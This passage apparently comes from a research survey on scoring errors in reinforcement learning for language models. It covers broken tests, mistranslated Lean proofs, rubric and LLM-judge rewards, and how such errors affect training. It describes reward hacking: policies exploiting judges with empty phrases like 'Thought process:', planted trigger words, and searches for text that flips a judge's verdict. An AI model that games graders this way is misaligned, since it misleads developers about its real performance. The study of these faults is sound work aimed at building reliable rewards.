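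Weak graders can also be found by testing them on correct outputs that have been deliberately corrupted. Rajan did this for a benchmark of scientific tasks. Of 40 graders, 35 accepted nothing clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, and it gave full marks when every position in the table read "not a number". Attempts to hack the graders had not found these faults, perhaps because an attacker looks for an easier way to earn the reward, and a corrupted correct output is no easier to produce than a correct one.

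### Test suites that reject correct programs

Developers write tests for their own fix, so the tests may depend on details that another correct fix would not share. The people who screened SWE-bench Verified tried to remove tasks with such tests. According to Rajan, OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from the screened set in early 2026 and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Models often failed these tasks, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. OpenAI also audited a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

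The same fault is common in training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 programming tasks. They point out that such collections admit a task after two test runs, one on the original code, which has to fail, and one on the gold patch, which has to pass. Those two runs prove that at least one patch can earn the reward, but not that other correct fixes will earn it too or that incorrect ones won't.

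The researchers had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each *assertion*, a single condition that a test requires. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct fix, each model wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the relevant detail. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a patch that the model that wrote it judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed, each reviewed the other's patch.

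Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55 per cent) had at least one assertion that rejects correct fixes. About half of these tasks test for behaviour that isn't requested in the issue. Others require a particular function name, an exact string or an arbitrary design choice. One test calls a private method that the issue never mentions.

The count depends on what the models classified as reasonable. Both models upheld 963 of the verdicts, which would put the share at 48 per cent. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that in 33 of them neither the issue nor the code settled the detail in question. The share may therefore be somewhat below 55 per cent. But the audit seldom missed a fault, since a random sample of 79 cleared tasks contained only two.

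In one task from pandas, a data-analysis library, the issue calls for phasing out one way of passing in data but doesn't specify the wording of the warning to users. The hidden test requires the exact sentence from the gold patch. In one group of eight completions, every patch added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording.

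The designers meant to reward fixing the issue, and all eight patches added the warning the issue called for. But training on this group favours the warning's official wording, which a model could hardly produce unless it had seen the library's later code.

Zhang and colleagues repaired some faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and removed the rest. On one task, one added sentence raised successes from none to seven out of eight. Their audited collection has 1,087 tasks.

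To test whether the audit mattered, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty, three times each. The percentages are the share of attempts at tasks outside the training set that succeeded.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
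| Original, without those the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The audited tasks led to gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks over the original tasks. Scores from the three runs on each set of tasks overlap on each benchmark, but when averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks scored higher than every run on original tasks. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had been repaired, so the experiment mainly tests replacing bad tasks with good ones.

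The third row of the table shows the effect of dropping tasks that the model never solved, which developers often do because they assume these are too hard. Among the original tasks, 74 per cent of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks therefore removes many faulty tests, but it brought no clear benefit.

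GRPO gets no training signal from a group with equal rewards, so a task that the model never solves has no effect, whether or not its tests are faulty. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did affect training, and they accounted for 19.5 per cent of all groups with unequal rewards. The filter kept them because it uses only the pass rate. The researchers could not find the harmful errors from the rewards alone and had to trace rewards back to individual assertions.

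SWE-Gym's tests also accept faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues found that of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks, 26.1 per cent broke something that had worked before. One pandas patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's arguments. Rajan found a much lower rate in SWE-smith, 6.9 per cent, but counted only errors on cases that the issue describes, not damage to existing behaviour. The patches in the two audits also came from different models. These rates don't measure whether rewarding such patches harms the trained model.

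### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof can be valid without solving the intended problem. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes its formal statement. But a person or, often, a language model first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and the kernel checks only the Lean version. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five collections of such translations and found many that do not match the original problem.

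Some translations into Lean are impossible to prove because they turn a true claim into a false one. This can happen when a problem is about integers and the translator declares the variables as natural numbers. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so the rule (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 3. No policy can earn the reward on a problem whose translation is false.

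The original problem may be wrong as well. One problem concerns the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and defines u as y − 2x. It gives the general solution as:

```
x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n
```

For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so the left side of the equation is 4 + 25 − 1 = 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u, which gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. The Lean version added another mistake by leaving out the definition of u, so u could be any integer.

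Other translations are too easy. One included an inequality but left out the second half of the problem, which asked when the two sides are equal. Another, from a set of combinatorics problems, had assumptions that contradicted each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a policy could prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the reward would be a false positive.

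Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124 in a weaker form than he had intended. The problem had been mistranslated, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. The researchers checked 13 versions of the five collections, and many problems appear in several versions, so the same fault can be counted more than once. Some warnings may also be false alarms, so the total is not an error rate. A computer could confirm the fault for 398 of the warnings, for example by finding numbers that make the theorem false. Half of these come from one collection of 325 problems, mostly because its files declare axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. In the largest collection, which has 5,560 problems, the checks confirmed 141 faults.

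The faults make some scores too low and others too high. The researchers corrected 20 statements with confirmed faults and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the faulty versions, but after correction one solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. A collection with both kinds of fault could have a plausible overall score while many of its individual rewards are wrong.

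The software around the kernel can also accept a proof that the kernel has not properly checked. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success although the kernel had not checked the proof in the ordinary way. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Rajan found a similar weakness in a recent benchmark, where a grader accepted a Lean proof that disabled the kernel's check. Unlike a bad translation, these are verifier errors, and developers can prevent many by updating Lean, restricting commands and listing the axioms each proof uses.

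No setting in Lean can confirm that a translation matches what its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had language models compare translations with the original problems, using 92 problems whose faults were already known. GPT-5.2 detected 91 per cent of the faults, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. It can shorten the list of statements to inspect, but someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to compare each remaining statement with the original problem.

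## Language-model judges and rubrics as rewards, 2025 and 2026

Developers use language-model judges for tasks that answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers cannot score well. Those tools need something definite to compare a completion with, and most of the work people want from a language model, such as advising a patient or explaining a contract, has no answer key. Even when an expert has written a reference answer, it may be a full sentence that a program cannot reliably match to a completion.

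Given the question, a reference-based judge checks whether the completion agrees with a trusted answer. A rubric-based judge instead checks which of a rubric's criteria the completion meets.

### Comparing a completion with a reference answer

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained policies on university exam questions in 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the policy had to write its own answer. Their judge reads the question, the expert's answer and the last line of the completion, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward can be that verdict, or a *soft* reward computed from the probabilities the judge gives to the two verdicts:

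```
reward = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))
```

For example, if the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

The table shows the share of test questions that a 7-billion-parameter policy answered correctly after training with two algorithms. Before training, the policy answered 15.0 per cent correctly.

| Reward | REINFORCE (a simpler algorithm) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
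| Exact match with the reference | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| Judge's verdict, 0 or 1 | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Judge's soft reward | 31.2% | 30.3% |

The test may overstate how well the judge works as a reward, because Su and colleagues graded the test answers with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model whose verdicts they had used to train the judge. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could therefore also have done well on the test. Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on 500 answers, so this is less of a concern for ordinary answers. On benchmarks outside the training data, the policy trained with the judge beat the one trained with exact matching by smaller margins, 1.0 point in maths and 2.3 points on general questions.

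A judge can also recover correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. After counting such answers, Xu and colleagues trained a small judge to review only the checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised policies' scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent slower. But any wrong answer the judge approves is a new false positive, and Xu and colleagues did not report how often that happens.

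### Turning a rubric into one number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

```
reward = (w_1 × c_1 + ... + w_k × c_k) / (w_1 + ... + w_k)
```

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours to treat dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The full rubric has seven items, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose one completion gives the right dose and nothing else, while another calculates the 780, explains the danger of correcting too quickly, and then recommends 400.

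| Criterion | Weight | Right dose, no explanation | Wrong dose, good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 5/14 = 0.36 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The answer with the wrong dose scores higher even though the judge made no mistakes. If most people prefer the answer with the right dose, this three-item rubric fails the preference-order check. The weight on the dose would have to be above 9 to reverse the order.

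In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with fixed ones, such as 1 for "essential" and 0.7 for "important", which leaves the order in this example unchanged. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This produced the best policies overall, but the single score doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

Rubrics are useful even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad steps in a mathematical solution. A final-answer checker would reward the same solution as long as the answer was right.

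### What judges wrongly accept

Unlike rule-based checkers, judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Cai and colleagues on a set of maths problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Exceptions include a maths reward model that accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39 per cent of correct ones.

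Some judges approve replies with no content at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a policy in training began to produce little except phrases like "Thought process:", which its judge kept rewarding. They then sent ten such replies to a range of judges, each of which also had the question and the reference answer. These are the approval rates on questions from many subjects:

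| Reply | Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| "Solution" | 69.6% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The rates also depend on the questions. On another set, o1 approved the reply "Thought process:" 10.8 per cent of the time. The judge that Su and colleagues trained approved a blank reply to 0.2 per cent of the questions in the table's set, which resembled its training data, but to 11.5 per cent of those in the other set.

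Using a larger judge did not reliably help. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 approved 51 per cent of the empty replies on average, compared with 9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority of several verdicts did not reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably, but the judge then cannot use the question to interpret an answer, for example to tell that 0.5π is an angle.

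These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist these phrases, but an attacker can look for others. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Li, Wu and Liu that searches a judge's likely outputs for text that flips its verdict. This method raised false-positive rates above 90 per cent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer fooled judges based on Llama 27.5 to 58 per cent of the time, and those based on Qwen and Gemma at most 23 per cent of the time.

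### Why adding judges helps so little

Developers often hope that judges from different companies will catch one another's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

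```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)
                = 2.18
```

At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. Kohli estimates that this figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if the models had made mistakes independently. Using only the best judge from each company gave 1.93 effective votes, which was no improvement.

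Some of these questions divide people too, so a "wrong" verdict may just match a minority view. But even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on a separate task, picking the better of two responses, which is closer to what a judge does in training. On that task the panel was right 92.7 per cent of the time and its best member 95.5 per cent, although a developer needs correct labels to know which member is best. Kohli did not test panels as a source of reward, but the majority vote that Everitt and colleagues analysed works only when few sources are wrong at once, and these judges were often wrong together.

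### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

When a rubric reward goes wrong, the judge may have misapplied the criteria (a verifier error) or the criteria may be incomplete (a specification error). In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured verifier errors by keeping the rubric and changing the judge, and specification errors by keeping the judges and removing the rubric.

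They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded completions against the same rubrics, but they never used its grades as reward.

On the original model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent of the medical criteria. False positives made up 10.3 per cent of all its medical verdicts, and false negatives 6.8 per cent. If a completion meets 30 of 100 criteria, a judge with those error rates would credit it with meeting 33.5 on average, and 10.3 of those credits, almost a third, would be mistakes.

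Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They called a new credit wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Subject | Training judge | Share of new credit that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
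| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak medical judge. That judge's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give full credit to a completion that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit a completion for explaining the partial dose when it only mentions that the dose is partial. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

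Training with the weak judge still improved the policy's score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316.

The researchers then asked the panel to compare the final policy from the strong judge's medical run with the original model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

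The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. The trained policy's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness, and they were nearly three times as long. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing the facts it should include. A more accurate judge cannot fix this because it still applies the same incomplete list, although in the medical runs answers lost only about half as much overall quality with the strong judge as with the weak one.

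The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. When the panel graded without a rubric, its instructions included scoring conciseness and rating a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably accounts for some of the preference for the original model. No person compared the two sets of answers. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the study's own questions.

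The panel is also an imperfect reference for the judge's errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared verdicts with experts' labels on other answers, the strong judge did about as well as the panel members. The panel may therefore be mistaken about some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credit that it counted as wrong under the strong judge. They also trained only once per setting, and their evidence about the rubrics' structure is correlational.

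### Better rubrics

A reference answer can help a model write a better rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on one part of HealthBench and tested them on another. The policies scored 35.9 per cent when the model writing the rubrics had seen a reference answer and 32.0 per cent when it had not. Policies trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8 per cent, and those trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference scored 23.9 per cent.

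The medical and science rubrics had few criteria for things to avoid, but adding more might not help. In a separate test by Gunjal and colleagues, removing such criteria left the score at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that a language model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the negative criteria it writes may be too vague to help. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in their training runs and graded the policies in their main comparison, so some gains may reflect its tendency to give too much credit.

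*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a similar idea for everyday instructions. A model drafts answers of varying quality, lists the ways they could fail and turns these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and a program also checks items such as how often a letter appears. In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then gave every checklist a maximum-weight item that requires the response to address the request directly and stay on topic.

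They used the scores to choose the better answer in each pair and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those choices. The table shows results on two instruction-following tests.

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
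| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The model improved when the judge used a checklist but got worse when the same judge worked without one. Checklists were the only method that improved results on all five of the study's benchmarks, although Skywork did much better than checklists on one test of general conversation.

Yet Gupta and Joshi point out that the checklist judge is less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two responses. A developer who chose a scorer by its RewardBench result would have picked one that trained a worse policy on most of these tests. The choice of training pairs may explain part of this, because the checklist method kept only pairs that differed greatly on at least one item, while the reward models could compare only overall scores. Large differences in accuracy still matter.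 In an experiment by Yan and colleagues that the survey cites, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, and those that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

As another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy does not keep optimising against the same list. It cannot add criteria missing from the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

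### Retraining judges on their failures

Zhao and colleagues retrained two judges to reject empty openings. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges almost never approved the ten test replies on most questions, even though none of those replies was in the new data. On one harder set, the larger judge still approved a lone comma 5.1 per cent of the time. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. They tested the judges on fixed replies and did not train a policy against them.

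Li, Wu and Liu tested a retrained judge during training. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining on the text their search had found cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A fresh search then found new text that fooled the retrained judges 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time.

Developers can retrain a judge only on failures they have found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in a rubric judge to see which ones a policy would discover. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that had no information about the judge flagged all six of the runs with exploited biases.

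A stronger judge may also make failures harder to find. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which the same survey describes, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not. Policies hacked the non-reasoning judges at every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge used to detect hacking. These policies won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

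## What scoring errors do to a model in training

Answer checkers often reject correct answers, test suites accept wrong programs, and judges give credit too easily. Many policies trained on such scores still improve, while a few collapse. The simplest explanation for this difference assumes that a checker's mistakes don't depend on what the policy writes.

### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a wrong completion earns the reward with probability a, the false-positive rate, and a right one misses it with probability b, the false-negative rate. Suppose also that a and b are the same for every completion. A right completion then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the expected gap is:

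```
J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b
```

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 30% of right ones (b = 0.3), right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. J is the difference, 0.6. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative if wrong answers earn more than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such a checker. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. Let p be the policy's chance of getting a question wrong and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, p changes at this rate:

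```
change in p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²
```

J is the only term on the right-hand side that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction of training. Wrong answers disappear if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative, while at zero the policy drifts without direction. A small positive J should only slow learning, an effect Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate", so at J = 0.5 the policy needs about twice as many steps to get as far as it would at J = 1.

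The theory has two exceptions. If a policy never gets a question right, training has no correct answer to reinforce. If training includes a KL divergence penalty, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so random errors lower its final accuracy however long it trains.

To test the theory, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 programming problems, without a KL penalty. They ran the real tests on each program the model wrote, then flipped the results at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8 per cent of new problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs.

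| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with more training.

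False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The start of training explains this better than Rad and colleagues' formulas for the end of training, which they connect it to. Those formulas favour the checker with only false positives, which did worse here. On a question that the policy gets right 13 per cent of the time, the checker with only false negatives rarely gives a reward, so σ is small (0.19) and J/σ is about 1.6. The checker with only false positives rewards most completions, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7.

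In other experiments, some models tolerated much more random error than others. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for a chosen share of questions. With 40 per cent flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. With half flipped (J = 0), it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts slower learning at that value. J depends only on the checker, so it cannot explain why two models respond so differently to the same error rate.

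The survey also describes a study that used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, where random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training settings may have caused part of that drop.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

An average error rate can also mislead because it describes the policy that a developer measured, and training changes the policy. Suppose a checker rewards every completion that contains a certain word but makes no other mistakes. If the word appears in 0.5 per cent of both right and wrong completions, the false-positive rate is 0.5 per cent and J is 0.995, so the simple model predicts almost perfect training. If the measured policy solves 20 per cent of tasks, its average reward is about 0.2, but a policy that always writes the word gets 1.0. The checker rewards every wrong answer from that policy, so a is 1 and J is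 0.

The model may not learn to use the word during training. The word appears in only about 4 per cent of groups of eight completions, and right answers, which earn the same reward, are 40 times as common. The model might still learn it, because the word earns the reward on every question, while the right answer differs from one question to the next.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They gave models sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker. Each main run lasted 500 steps, and each step used 64 new questions with four completions per question. The table shows accuracy on new questions after training.

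| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
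| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The LaTeX error did almost no lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid the bracket. The tolerance for near misses stopped progress early. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

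With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The word "python" is just as easy to type, but instead of adding it to their usual answers, the policies wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They compute each completion's advantage from the true rewards and average it over the completions that contain the trigger. A negative value means that completions with the trigger tend to be worse than average. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. These four show the pattern:

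| Trigger | Share of completions at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy learned to solve the sums without using it. Every trigger in this comparison initially appeared in at least 5 per cent of completions, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer ones.

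Whether a policy exploits an error also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with the "python" checker, never wrote the word, and training went as well as with a perfect checker. An audit of the checker's code would have found the same fault whether or not the model exploited it.

How often the word is rewarded matters too. When "python" was rewarded only half the time, the base models did not exploit it. At 80 per cent, training was much slower, but neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen's accuracy fell and then recovered. A likely reason is that a policy relying on the word would earn an average reward of about 0.5 or 0.8, while one that solves the sums can earn around 0.9.

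A checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the checker's tolerance for near misses by accepting them only above the right answer, or only below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies did worse, probably because the reward pushed their estimates in one direction.

False negatives can also change a model's behaviour. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have noticed the delay but not how the models' language had changed.

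The study uses one arithmetic task and planted errors, but its main results held over three seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Real judges can have similar triggers. Gupta and Joshi report that 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:" in the run where Zhao and colleagues noticed the empty replies.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Test suites contain accidental errors. These recur every time the tests run, so they do not average out as random flips would. Zhang (2026) tested what such errors do to training in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and *preregistered* the experiment by fixing its main comparisons before collecting the data.

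The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on 250 exercises, five times with the MBPP tests as the reward and five times with the MBPP+ tests, keeping everything else the same. Zhang then used the MBPP+ tests to score all ten models on exercises outside the training set.

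The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on the new exercises, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that the leaky tests had rewarded but that failed the extra tests, and confirmed 47.6 per cent of them, about 1,340, as wrong. The others did not show a real bug, so the inflation partly reflects faults in the extra tests.

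The policy doesn't seem to have learned to produce more false positives. Their share was at its long-run level from the first training steps and did not grow when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different and none showed signs of deliberate cheating.

This helps reconcile the result with the collapses. "Python" earned the reward on every sum, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise earns nothing on the next. The errors were systematic but had no common trigger that the policy could learn. The tests also rewarded correct programs, so the policy could keep improving at the real task. A trick that works everywhere, such as the astropy patch that detects when a test is running, could have a very different effect.

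The policies were also small, and 800 steps on short exercises may not be enough for them to find a subtler exploit. The main measurements were similar in two other small models, and the share of false positives did not grow in either.

Zhang could predict which exercises would produce more wrong rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each exercise, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this count and the amount of wrongly rewarded code in training was 0.80. The count did not predict damage to the model, because the wrong rewards caused hardly any.

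Errors tied to single questions can harm a model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Doing this for 10 per cent of questions lowered the average score over five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and doing it for all of them lowered it by 9.8. Although 16.4 per cent of the "wrong" answers turned out to be correct, one might still expect replacing the whole answer key to do far more damage than this.

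### Random rewards that raised scores

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't track correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, rewards for the right format by 13.8, and rewards for incorrect answers by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

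A random reward has J = 0, so the simple model predicts no improvement. Rad and colleagues' programming runs came close to this, with the score rising by 0.6 points. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models also gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

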